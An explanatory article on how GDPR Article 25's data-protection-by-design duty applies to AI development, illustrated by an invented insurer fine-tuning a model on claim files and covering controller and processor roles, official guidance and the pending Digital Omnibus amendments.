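# Data protection by design under GDPR Article 25 in the development of AI systems

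## What does Article 25 say, and what law surrounds it?

Data protection by design is the legal duty to build protection for people's data into a system while planning it. In Europe, this duty comes from Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 25 also requires data protection by default, which concerns what a system does when nobody has changed its settings. Both duties have applied since 25 May 2018. The article doesn't specify any technology, so it applies to both a sports club's membership database and a large language model.

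An invented insurer can illustrate nearly every term in the GDPR. To build an assistant for its claims handlers, the insurer downloads an open-weight language model (one whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to run) and trains it further on 1.2 million past claim files, some with medical reports. It rents computing from a US-owned cloud company and pays annotators in India to label examples.

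### The basic terms

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The link to a person can be indirect, so a claim file without a name is still personal data if the date and place of the accident would identify the claimant. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If no such means would identify anyone, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it. Pseudonymisation, which falls short of anonymisation, replaces identifiers so that the data can be linked to a person only by using extra information held separately, such as a table matching codes to names. For the invented insurer, which holds the table, the coded files remain personal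 data.

Medical reports belong to the special categories in Article 9, along with data on matters such as religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The GDPR forbids processing data in these categories unless a listed exception applies.

Processing covers practically anything done with personal data, from collection to erasure. Labelling claim files and training a model on them are both processing.

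The controller is the person or body that, alone or with others, decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The invented insurer is a controller. Its cloud company and annotation firm would ordinarily be processors, though the roles are harder to tell apart when several firms shape one system. Each member state has a supervisory authority, an independent regulator such as France's CNIL or Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which investigates complaints and can impose fines. These regulators sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidance. The guidance does not bind courts, but a controller that departs from it should expect to explain why.

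Article 5 sets out the principles that all processing must respect:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal basis, treat people fairly and be open with them.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for specific, stated purposes and do nothing incompatible with those later.
- Data minimisation: use only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.
- Accuracy: keep data correct, and erase or fix errors without delay.
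- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: secure data against misuse, loss and damage.
- Accountability: take responsibility for all of this and be able to prove it.

Article 25 adds no further principle. It governs how, and from what moment, a controller must put these ones into practice.

### Paragraph 1: protection by design

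The first paragraph of Article 25 is a single sentence of more than a hundred words. It mainly requires that the controller implement appropriate technical and organisational measures that carry out the data protection principles effectively, and the rest of the sentence qualifies this requirement.

Article 25 binds only the controller and does not mention processors. Article 32, on security, uses much of the same language but binds processors as well. The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), the main official reading of Article 25, nevertheless hold the controller responsible under that article for how its processors handle the data, and tell it to review their operations regularly.

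Measures can take almost any form, and the Board's examples include pseudonymisation, malware detection, staff training and contract terms that oblige a processor to minimise data. Article 25 itself names only pseudonymisation, as an example. There is therefore no fixed list that a controller can work through to comply, and the absence of one particular technique is not enough for a regulator to find a breach.

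The key words in the sentence are "appropriate" and "effective". The EDPB considers a measure appropriate if it suits its purpose, which is to make the principles effective. Each measure must produce the result the controller intended in the specific processing, and the controller must be able to show that it does. The EDPB suggests using performance indicators, such as error rates or the time taken to answer people's requests, but accepts a reasoned explanation instead. If the invented insurer redacted names from its claim files, the effectiveness of that measure would depend on how many names the redaction missed, which the insurer would need to have checked.

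The sentence also requires the controller to act at two stages. The first is the "determination of the means for processing", when the controller decides how the processing will work. The EDPB includes buying software, hardware and services in this stage. The second is the processing itself, so the controller must keep reviewing its measures for as long as the processing lasts. Systems older than the GDPR are not exempt. Under the guidelines, a controller that cannot make an old system comply may not use it for personal data.

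Finally, the controller must take four factors into account when choosing its measures:

- The state of the art is the current level of technology and organisational practice. In a footnote the guidelines borrow from a 1978 German constitutional ruling to place it between scientific research and generally accepted practice: the most effective thing already on the market.
- The cost of implementation includes staff time as well as money.
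- The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing count as one factor. They take in the sensitivity of the data, the scale of the operation and what people would expect.
- The risks are those to people's rights and freedoms, by likelihood and severity. The company's own commercial risk is a different matter.

It is open to argument how much the four factors soften the duty. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, calls Article 25 a "qualified duty", and the text lists cost alongside the other factors without ranking them. The EDPB reads the qualification narrowly. Its plain-language summary, *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), allows a controller to choose the cheaper of two equally protective measures but calls cost "never an excuse" for going without effective protection. On that reading, the factors affect which measures a controller chooses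 but not its obligation to respect the principles. This fits the rest of the GDPR well, since Article 5 contains no exception for expense. Small firms have the same obligation as large ones.

### Paragraphs 2 and 3: defaults and certification

Paragraph 2 requires that, by default, the controller process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. A default is whatever a system does before anyone makes a choice. The requirement covers the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the accessibility of the data. The EDPB illustrates the limits on amount and extent with a web form that should not demand a date of birth to send a receipt, and a shop finder that should not reuse a customer's location for advertising unless the customer opts in. The controller must also not, by default, make personal data accessible to "an indefinite number of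 natural persons" unless the individual concerned intervenes, so it cannot publish someone's profile on the open internet without asking them.

The EDPB applies the four factors to the design of default settings too, although paragraph 2 does not repeat them and so looks stricter than paragraph 1 when read alone. Under its guidelines, the duty also covers off-the-shelf software, and a controller should switch off any function that lacks a legal basis or does not fit the controller's purposes. If a downloaded model comes with a chat interface that saves every conversation, for example, the controller would need to check whether that function has a legal basis and fits its purposes.

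Under paragraph 3, a controller may use an approved certification to help demonstrate compliance. A regulator weighs the certification as evidence, and the controller remains responsible for compliance even with a certification.

### Recital 78 and the fines

Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a regulation's articles. They help readers interpret the law but create no duties of their own. Recital 78 gives examples of suitable measures, such as pseudonymising data as soon as possible and enabling people to monitor what happens to their data. Its language is weaker for companies that make software and other products, which "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account and to make sure that their customers can comply.

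This leaves a gap for AI. The company that published the open-weight model has the Article 25 duty for any personal data it processed as a controller during its own training, but as a producer it has no such duty to the hypothetical insurer. The EDPB tries to close the gap through buyers. It tells controllers not to choose producers whose systems fail to support compliance, because the controllers will be held accountable. How well that works depends on the buyer's bargaining power, and someone downloading a free model has little.

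The maximum fine for breaching Article 25 is €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures double for breaches of the Article 5 principles. A badly designed system can easily breach both articles, in which case the total fine for the same or linked processing may not exceed the higher maximum. If the invented insurer had a turnover of €3 billion, the two maximums would be €60 million and €120 million. Regulators must also consider a company's Article 25 measures when setting fines for other GDPR breaches. They can also restrict or ban the processing, which may harm an AI project more than a fine would.

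### From slogan to statute

Data protection by design was familiar to software engineers well before the GDPR, and had already appeared in binding law. In the 1990s engineers and regulators spoke of privacy-enhancing technologies, tools such as encryption that reduce the personal data a system exposes. Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, extended the idea from individual tools to whole systems and organisations and called it "privacy by design". The law firm Bird & Bird lists the seven principles that came to define it: act before harm occurs, make privacy the default, embed it in the design, keep full functionality, secure data through their whole life, be transparent and respect the user. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, traces Article 25 to an earlier recommendation to consider data protection "already at the planning stage" of information systems.

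Much of this survives in Article 25, but the legal duty differs from the slogan in important ways. Article 25 binds controllers rather than everyone who builds a system, and a regulator can enforce it. As Taylor Wessing explains it, the slogan's "positive sum, not zero sum" principle means avoiding trade-offs between privacy and security while accommodating every legitimate objective, whereas Article 25 provides for trade-offs and lists what the controller must weigh. Article 25 also covers more than secrecy, because the measures must serve all the Article 5 principles. An assistant that kept all its data confidential but repeatedly produced false statements about claimants would still have a problem with accuracy. For the same reason, the EDPB warns that privacy-enhancing technologies alone do not necessarily satisfy the article.

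### The vocabulary of AI

The GDPR does not define AI. The working terms come from the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Board wrote to answer questions from the Irish authority.

An AI model, as the opinion uses the term, is an algorithm that is produced by training and whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters. In a neural network, these include the weights on the connections between layers of nodes. During training, the model learns its task from data as a procedure adjusts the weights until most outputs are correct. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. An AI system is the larger product that contains the model and the other components needed to use it, such as a user interface. Inference is the step from an input to an output, for instance from a claims handler's question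 to the assistant's answer.

The opinion divides a model's life into two phases. Development covers everything before deployment, including writing code, collecting and preparing training data, and training. Deployment covers the model's use and may include any later operation. Fine-tuning can fall in either phase, depending on the circumstances. The invented insurer fine-tunes the model before its assistant goes live, so its fine-tuning counts as development, even though the original developer released the model long before.

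The opinion calls data protection by design "an essential safeguard" for authorities to assess in both phases, but lists Article 25 among the provisions it does not analyse. To find out what the duty requires, AI developers have to consult the Board's 2020 guidelines, which were written for all kinds of processing.

### The law in force and the law proposed

As of early December 2026, the 2016 text of Article 25 is still in force, but changes to the GDPR provisions around it are under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act to cut compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Both the Council, which is made up of member states' governments, and the European Parliament must agree to the GDPR changes.

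The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Talks between the institutions can start only when Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Parliament has many proposed amendments to consider, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of them for its *Ranking*. In October, Rudl reported that Parliament was due to settle its position in February. An undated notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*, reports that Parliament has paused its negotiations because of splits inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The notice's content suggests that the pause came after Rudl's report, in which case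 Parliament seems unlikely to settle its position by February.

A controller planning an AI system today must therefore plan under the existing GDPR. It should still follow the negotiations, including any amendments that leave the text of Article 25 unchanged. The by-design duty applies to personal data and implements the Article 5 principles, so a change to the definition of personal data would also change the duty's reach.

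The EU AI Act of 2024 is a separate law, with its own definitions and duties for those who supply and use AI systems. Its amendments have also moved faster. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved simplification measures for the law in June 2026. The invented insurer may owe duties under both laws for the same assistant, and meeting the AI Act's requirements would not excuse a breach of Article 25.

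## When does the duty begin for an AI system, and what counts as enough?

The by-design duty begins while a controller is still deciding how its processing will work, which in an AI project can be months before anyone trains a model. The EDPB reads the "means" of processing broadly, to include everything from a system's architecture to its screen layout. In one of its examples, an insurance company wants to use AI to help calculate risk. The EDPB considers the company to be already determining the means when it chooses a vendor's application and when it decides how to train it.

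Several early choices largely settle what will happen to personal data later:

- Whether to use machine learning at all. A program that follows written rules may need no past files, whereas a model that learns from examples needs the examples.
- The type of model. A nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new case with stored old ones, cannot run without its training data, so every copy of the model includes them. A neural network can run without them, although it may have memorised some.
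- The data sources. Files that a company gathered for another purpose come with legal limits that later engineering cannot remove.
- The supplier. The EDPB describes a bank that writes its data protection requirements into the tender for a new loan platform, because adding them afterwards might be very costly or too late.

### Can a plan breach the duty?

Suppose the invented insurer signs a three-year contract for a training platform that cannot delete individual files. Even though it has not uploaded anything yet, it has not met its duty under Article 25 to choose, at that stage, means that can carry out the storage limitation principle.

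The wording of the GDPR suggests that the duty begins before any processing does. This answers most of the objection the insurer might raise, that the regulation applies to the processing of personal data and a company with only a plan is not processing any. Article 25 applies both when a controller decides how to process data and when it processes the data, and mentioning the decision would be pointless if the duty began only with processing. The GDPR also defines a controller by its decisions about purposes and means, not by its possession of data. And Article 58 lets a regulator warn a controller that processing it intends to carry out is likely to break the law.

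The objection is stronger when a plan is abandoned. If the insurer cancelled the contract before uploading a file, the missing measures would have left nobody's data unprotected, and a fine would be hard to justify. A regulator would probably never hear of it. In practice, the duty exists from the planning stage, but penalties are likely only once processing begins. By then the insurer could not excuse itself by promising to fix the platform soon, because its failure began the day it signed the contract.

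AI projects rarely leave much time between the decision and the processing. Collecting training data is processing, and so is opening old claim files to see which ones are suitable.

### What is due at each stage

Two sets of official guidance divide an AI project into stages. The more detailed on design is the *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (June 2025) from the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. It recommends measures for developing and operating AI systems. It is mainly for companies that make AI systems, and it generally treats these companies as controllers during design and development. Its four phases are design, development, introduction, and operation with monitoring.

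The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, which have an equivalent by-design duty under a separate data protection regulation. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (November 2025) sets out nine phases. Private companies are outside its scope but can still use its technical advice.

The table combines the two schemes into six stages up to release. Most of the evidence listed comes from the German guidance.

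| Stage | Decision | Evidence to keep | German phase | EDPS phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether the purpose needs machine learning or personal data | Purpose, legal basis, alternatives and reasons for rejecting them | Design | Inception and analysis |
| Design | Architecture, candidate algorithms, supplier | Experiments behind the choice; a procedure for people's requests | Design | Inception and analysis |
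| Data collection and preparation | Sources, categories and volume; what to remove | A description of each dataset's contents, origin and original purpose; who prepared it and how | Design, then development | Data acquisition and preparation |
| Training | Where to train and who has access | Locations, access rights, outside services; the expected effect of each data category | Development | Development |
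| Validation | Whether the model meets its targets | Results on data kept out of training; tests for leaks of training data | Development | Verification and validation |
| Release | Default settings; what to ship with the model | Which settings the controller fixed and which users can change | Introduction | Deployment |

The schemes differ most at the two ends of a project. At the start, the Datenschutzkonferenz expects the controller to record whether synthetic or anonymised data would serve the purpose, and which experiments support the chosen design. The EDPS's checklist of risks by phase lists only algorithmic bias at inception and adds excessive data collection at the data acquisition phase. That is late for Article 25, because by then the controller has usually chosen an architecture and so roughly settled how much data it needs. The German scheme is therefore the better guide for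 the planning stage.

The EDPS divides a system's life after release into monitoring, continuous validation for systems that keep learning, re-evaluation and retirement, while the German scheme has a single phase. The EDPS also covers buying an AI system, and recommends evaluating the risks before committing any budget. The Datenschutzkonferenz expressly leaves out the questions that arise when a company builds on someone else's model, as the invented insurer does, though it considers much of its advice relevant there too. It does tell controllers to check that a pre-trained model is trustworthy before training it further, because an attacker may have tampered with the weights.

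Some of the German advice affects the project's timetable. If the controller must inform people that it is collecting their data, the Datenschutzkonferenz wants a reasonable interval between informing them and starting to train, so that they can exercise their rights first. A project manager who learns of this a week before a booked training run is too late to plan for it. In the same guidance, the Datenschutzkonferenz prefers a model that the controller can retrain quickly after an erasure request, provided that it performs well enough, but the controller can act on this preference only while the choice of model is still open.

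### How the four factors set the standard

The four factors determine how much protection is enough under Article 25, which doesn't require perfection. The EDPB treats the state of the art as a moving standard. A measure that was once adequate may stop being so, and a controller that fails to keep up may fall out of compliance without changing anything in its system. Methods of extracting training data from AI models improve, so a model that resisted every known attack at its release could fail the same kind of test a year later. The EDPB suggests contracts that oblige suppliers to report changes in the state of the art. Someone who downloads a free model usually has no such contract and must follow the research themselves.

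In high-risk cases the Datenschutzkonferenz goes further, saying that a controller may sometimes need the state of *science*, meaning techniques still in research, to reduce the risk to a defensible level. Its example is machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data. This requirement is hard to derive from "state of the art", which the EDPB ties to what the market already offers. It follows more naturally from the risk factor. If nothing on the market reduces the risk enough, the controller must either make an experimental technique work or drop the processing. The Datenschutzkonferenz accepts that even research techniques may fall short, in which case the system may have to stay switched off. It also requires proof that any unlearning succeeded, so a controller cannot meet the standard just by trying it.

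The EDPB expects a controller to budget for carrying out all the data protection principles, because cost never excuses weak protection. If the hypothetical insurer could not afford to redact 1.2 million files properly, the cost would not justify redacting them badly. It could use fewer files, choose a design that does not train on them, or drop the project.

The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing can raise or lower the standard. The characteristics the EDPB lists under "nature" include special category data, unequal power between the parties and unpredictable processing. Training a language model on claimants' medical reports involves all three. The controller must also assess the risks case by case. It may use standard checklists, but they don't replace its own assessment. That assessment is separate from the formal impact assessment that Article 35 sometimes requires.

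### What could an effectiveness indicator for a model be?

Most published scores for AI models measure ability, so they are of little help in judging whether data protection is effective. The EDPS distinguishes statistical accuracy, or how often a system gives the right answer, from the legal principle of accuracy, which concerns whether personal data are correct. A model could do well on a general knowledge test and still falsely state that a claimant has an illness.

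A useful indicator measures how well one of the Article 5 principles works in the controller's own processing. For the insurer's assistant, candidates include:

- Data minimisation: the share of names that redaction misses.
- Confidentiality: the number of training passages that testers can extract in a fixed number of attempts.
- Accuracy: the share of statements about claimants that contradict the underlying file, in a sample of the assistant's summaries.
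- Fairness: the difference in error rates between groups of claimants.
- Storage limitation: the share of expired files still present in the training set or its backups.

At this scale, even a low miss rate can leave many names in the training data. Suppose the 1.2 million files contain an average of five names each, or 6 million in total. A redaction tool that catches 99% of them leaves 60,000. Staff could test the tool by checking a random sample of names by hand. If they checked 3,000 and found no misses, they could be about 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 0.1% (by the rule of thumb of three divided by the sample size). Even a rate of 0.1% would leave 6,000 names. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the files reveal and who can query the model.

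The EDPB lets controllers choose their own indicators, so they may be tempted to choose flattering ones or to set the target after seeing the result. The Datenschutzkonferenz partly addresses this by asking controllers to set target values for validation, state in advance how they expect each category of data to affect the model, and test that expectation during training. If the insurer predicted that claimants' ages would improve the assistant's summaries but found that they made no difference, it would have good reason to remove the ages.

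Some measures are hard to quantify, and for these a reasoned explanation is more honest than a number. If the insurer decided not to train on medical reports at all, it wouldn't need to give an error rate, but it would need to record why it left them out and how it made sure that none got in.

### The insurer's first decision: training or search?

The invented insurer is established in the EU and collected its 1.2 million claim files to settle claims. Besides the medical reports, the files contain letters, assessors' reports and staff notes, and they name witnesses, doctors and employees as well as claimants. The insurer wants its assistant to summarise files, find similar past claims and draft letters, while a human handler still decides every claim.

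The plan to fine-tune a downloaded model assumes that the assistant needs a model trained on the files. The EDPB says that a controller should first establish whether it can achieve its purpose with less personal data, or with none. The EDPS likewise recommends checking whether methods other than machine learning would solve the problem. The insurer has at least three options:

- Ordinary search finds files by keyword, date or type of claim. It needs no language model.
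- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a language model to the search. The system finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the handler's question. The model's weights do not change.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights by training on the files, and the model may memorise parts of them.

Search has a large advantage for data protection because the files stay in a database where the insurer can correct or delete them. A deleted file no longer appears in answers once the insurer updates the search index. By contrast, the EDPS explains that nobody can pick out the parameters in a trained neural network that represent one person's data, and that those parameters may also represent other people's. Search also suits part of the job better, because a handler who asks how the insurer settled a similar claim needs the actual file rather than a model's approximation of it.

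RAG still needs careful design, because a tool that searches every file could show a handler medical reports they have no reason to see. The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore tells operators to check, each time they add data to such a system, whether its users are allowed to see the new material. The German authorities have issued separate guidance on RAG, listed in a press release by the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025).

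Fine-tuning works better for teaching a model how to do a task, such as how to choose what goes in a good summary, than for storing facts about particular claims. The insurer has to decide whether it needs that enough to justify training on people's files. The Datenschutzkonferenz says that a controller should generally prefer the system that needs less personal data if it does the same job about as well. It recommends starting with small pilot studies and enlarging the dataset step by step only if necessary.

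The insurer could collect 300 typical requests from handlers, decide in advance what counts as a good enough answer, and try ordinary search and RAG first. If either met the target, the insurer would have no good case for training on the files. If neither did, it could fine-tune on 5,000 files and compare the results. The pilot would also process personal data, so it would need its own legal basis and protective measures.

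Suppose RAG found the right past claims, but the unmodified model's summaries kept omitting details that handlers rely on, such as an earlier injury. Suppose also that fine-tuning on 5,000 files, each with an example summary, corrected most of these omissions. The insurer would then have a documented reason to fine-tune the model, but no reason to use all 1.2 million files.

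## Who owes the duty when several organisations build one system?

If the hypothetical insurer goes ahead with fine-tuning, at least four organisations will have contributed to its assistant: the insurer, the developer that published the model, the cloud company and the annotation firm. Article 25 binds only the controllers among them. The GDPR assigns roles separately for each processing operation, so a company can be a controller for one operation, a processor for another and neither for a third.

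### Telling controllers from processors

The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors distinguish between the essential and non-essential means of processing. Only a controller may decide the essential means: which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may receive them. A processor may decide the non-essential means, which are practical matters such as the choice of software or the details of security, and remain a processor. Without this distinction, nearly every supplier would be a controller, because nearly every supplier makes some decisions about how it will process data.

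Whether an organisation is a controller or a processor depends on the facts, whatever the contract calls it. Under Article 28(10), a processor that begins to decide the purposes and means of processing for itself becomes a controller for that processing. For example, an annotation firm that kept copies of its client's files to train its own labelling tool would become a controller for that training and owe the by-design duty for it.

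Organisations that together decide the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. The EDPB also treats organisations as joint controllers when their separate decisions complement each other and the processing would be impossible without both parties. France's CNIL gives the example of hospitals that agree on a common protocol for federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the resulting changes to the model.

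Joint control can end partway through a chain of processing. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that an online clothes shop could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting visitors' data through an embedded Like button and sending that data to Facebook. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By the same reasoning, two companies could be jointly responsible for building a dataset while only one was responsible for the model that it later trained on the dataset. Each joint controller owes the by-design duty for its part, and Article 26 requires them to agree openly who does what.

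### The controller who never touched the data

In December 2023, the Court of Justice largely ruled out the possibility that a company could avoid being a controller by leaving all the data to a contractor (case C-683/21).

In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the National Public Health Centre to arrange the purchase of an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. A private company built the app, and the centre's staff emailed the company about the questions the app should ask. It appeared in app stores in April with a privacy policy that named both organisations as controllers. By late May, 3,802 people had entered their data. Because it lacked funding, the centre never bought the app. Lithuania's supervisory authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000.

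The centre argued that it had not acquired the app, approved its release or handled any of the data. The Court held that such a body can still be a controller if it commissioned the app and took part in deciding the purposes and means of the processing, unless it expressly objected before the app's release. The centre had wanted the app for its own public health task and had influenced the app's questions. The Court also held that organisations can be joint controllers without a formal agreement.

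The case was not decided under Article 25, but the definition of a controller is the same throughout the GDPR. A company that commissions a custom model, sets its purpose and specifies the records to train it on would probably be a controller of the training, even if it never saw a record. Cancelling the purchase later would not change that. A buyer of a finished product is in a different position because it had no part in the decisions about training, but it may still need to ask whether the training was lawful.

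The ruling also treats testing an IT system with real personal data as processing. It allows a regulator to fine a controller for what a processor did on its behalf, provided that the controller was at least negligent. The regulator cannot do so if the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have accepted.

The Court has continued to read "controller" broadly. In *Russmedia* (2025), it held that an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in an advert that a user had posted.

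### Roles along the AI supply chain

These tests usually give the following results:

- A dataset supplier that gathers data to sell or publish is a controller for doing so. If it collects only what one client specifies, for that client alone, it is the client's processor.
- A model developer is a controller for the personal data in its own training. If it also hosts the model and answers customers' queries on their instructions, it is their processor for those queries. If it reuses the queries to improve its own products, it is a controller for the reuse.
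- A cloud host is a processor for its customers' files. The EDPB takes this view even of a host that only stores encrypted data.
- An annotation contractor is a processor while it applies the client's labels to the client's files.
- A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use is a controller. A consultancy that does the same work on a client's files, to the client's specification, is a processor.
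- A company that uses a finished system is a controller for the personal data its staff enter and for its use of the answers, even if it trained nothing.

Suppliers of hosted models are the hardest to classify. A large supplier typically writes the terms, including how long it keeps customers' queries, yet the retention period is one of the essential means of processing, which the controller is supposed to decide. The EDPB says a supplier can offer a standard service and remain a processor as long as the customer receives a detailed description and makes the final decision to approve it. This keeps the roles clear, but it makes the customer responsible for a design it may have had no chance to change.

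### Why the AI Act's roles give different answers

The AI Act regulates products, so its two main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Neither definition depends on whether personal data are involved or on who decides what happens to them. The provider is the processor and the deployer is the controller in only some cases.

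| Case | AI Act role | GDPR role |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a general-purpose model on web text and publishes the weights | Provider | Controller for the training; no role in what downloaders do |
| The same developer hosts the model for business customers and follows their instructions | Provider | Processor for the customers' data |
| A software firm sells an AI system that runs only on the customer's servers, and has no access to it | Provider | No role in the customer's processing |
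| A company builds an AI tool for its own staff | Provider and deployer | Controller |
| A call centre uses an AI tool to summarise calls it takes for a client | Deployer | Processor |
| An annotation firm labels a client's files by hand | Usually none | Processor |

Even when a contract names a "provider" and a "deployer", the parties therefore still have to work out their GDPR roles separately, for each processing operation, to determine who owes the by-design duty.

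### The missing designers

In the third case in the table, the software firm owes its customers nothing under Article 25, even though it may have designed every feature that matters to data protection. Recital 78 only encourages producers to take data protection into account.

Bygrave criticised this in the 2017 article where he called Article 25 a qualified duty. He argued that the provision is not written clearly and directly for the people who engineer information systems, and gives them too little incentive to build privacy in. The criticism is stronger for AI, because a model's developer decides some things that no later controller can easily change, such as what went into the training data and how much of it the model memorised.

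The usual reply is that buyers pass the duty on to their suppliers. Under Article 28(1), a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees that the processing will meet the GDPR's requirements, which include Article 25. Recital 78 adds that public tenders should take data protection by design into account. If enough customers insist on data protection by design, suppliers will have a commercial reason to build it into their products.

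The contract that Article 28(3) requires between a controller and a processor need not include any specific commitment about design. It must oblige the processor to follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure, and delete or return them at the end. It must also oblige the processor to help with the controller's duties under Articles 32 to 36, which cover security, data breaches and impact assessments. This obligation to help does not extend to Article 25, so a controller that wants a specific design commitment has to ask for one.

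Long supply chains make the controller's task harder. A processor may hire other processors, known as sub-processors, if it has the controller's written authorisation and imposes the same data protection obligations on them. In Opinion 22/2024, the EDPB said controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however long the chain. The controller must verify that all of them offer sufficient guarantees, with deeper checks where the risk is higher. It can start from the information its own processor supplies and doesn't have to collect every contract down the chain, but it must ask for more if that information looks incomplete or wrong.

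### Can a small buyer pass the duty on?

Large buyers sometimes get suppliers to change their products. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges, advised its members against using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, after an impact assessment found four high risks. SURF then negotiated with Microsoft, and by September 2025 it no longer rated any of the risks as high.

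A physiotherapy practice with six staff has little influence over a large supplier whose hosted model it wants to use to draft patient notes. It can compare suppliers, choose a business account with an Article 28 contract and switch off functions it does not need. It cannot rewrite the contract or realistically inspect the supplier's servers. If the supplier announces a new sub-processor, the practice can object, but under many standard terms its only remedy is to cancel the service.

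The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors say that unequal bargaining power does not justify accepting terms that break data protection law, so the practice must find a compliant supplier or do without one.

The procurement argument therefore works best for features on which suppliers compete. Many promise business customers not to train on their data, for example, and a small buyer gets the same promise as a large one. The argument works badly for anything fixed during training, because the buyer cannot see it and the supplier will not retrain a model for one customer. Downloading a model instead of using a hosted one doesn't help, because the developer is then not a processor, so Article 28 requires no contract with it, and open licences commonly disclaim all warranties. Small buyers can do better by purchasing together, as SURF's members in effect did.

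### The proposal to bind processors

In April 2026, during negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the Council of the EU took up a more direct remedy, which would replace "the controller" with "the controller and processor" throughout the first two paragraphs of Article 25. The Commission had not proposed this change. Some member states had suggested it in writing, and Cyprus, which then held the Council Presidency and chaired the talks, put it into a compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note dated 17 April, sets out the amended article.

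The Presidency's reason was that controllers would find it easier to comply and to draw up contracts if their processors had the same duty. Extending the duty would help the physiotherapy practice, because its supplier would have to answer to a regulator for the hosted service's default settings, whether or not any customer had been able to negotiate them. The GDPR's provision on fines already covers processors' obligations under Articles 25 to 39, so it would need no change.

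How much processors would have to do is less clear. Draft Recital 39a, in the Presidency's compromise text of 21 May 2026, applies the duty to a processor only as far as "it relates to its own obligations" under the GDPR. Those obligations mainly concern security, record-keeping, sub-processors, transfers abroad and reporting breaches to the controller. The controller is responsible for the Article 5 principles, such as data minimisation and storage limitation. On a narrow reading, the amendment would add little to processors' existing security duty under Article 32.

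The end of the same recital supports a broader reading, since it says that the processor should apply data protection by design and by default to its "processing offer and services". An offer exists before any customer accepts it, so a cloud company would have to think about retention settings while designing its service. The broader reading gives the amendment a purpose, but the recital needs clearer wording if governments want that reading. On either reading, the controller alone would remain responsible for deciding the purposes and means.

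The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a Presidency note dated 11 June on the fourth compromise text, still lists the extension to processors among its simplification measures. That label fits controllers better than processors, because processors would gain a new duty.

Ireland took over the Council Presidency in July. Ambassadors examined an Irish compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it. They agreed the Council's mandate two weeks later, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The mandate is document ST 14756/26.

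The June list does not establish that the extension is in this mandate, because the Council changed other parts of the package in between. In June, for example, the Presidency declined to add an article on relying on legitimate interests to develop AI and left the matter to a recital. But according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the October mandate contains such an article. A processor should therefore check the GDPR amendments in ST 14756/26 before planning around the extension. Even if the extension is there, it is only a negotiating position, and processors have no duty under Article 25 today.

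The extension would also leave out any producer that is neither a controller nor a processor. A firm that sells software for its customers' own servers would still have no duty under Article 25 for its customers' processing. The developer of a downloaded model would have none either, because supplying a file of weights is not a processing service.

Two other EU laws apply to some of these producers, but neither covers all the data protection principles. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models, but it exempts most models released under free and open-source licences. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of many digital products to limit the data their products process to what is necessary. As adopted, it applies in full from December 2027, and it largely excludes free software that nobody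 supplies commercially.

### Who is who in the insurer's project

The roles in the invented insurer's project are fairly clear:

- The insurer is the controller for preparing the claim files, fine-tuning the model and using the assistant. It owes both the by-design and the by-default duty for all of this. Under the AI Act, it is probably both provider and deployer of the assistant.
- The model's developer was a controller for any personal data in the original training. It has no role in the insurer's processing.
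- The cloud company is a processor for the claim files, the training runs and the assistant's logs. It is a controller for its own billing records.
- The annotation firm is a processor if the insurer hires it directly, and a sub-processor if the cloud company supplies it. The annotators it employs have no separate role. The firm's location in India brings in the rules on transfers abroad but does not change its role.

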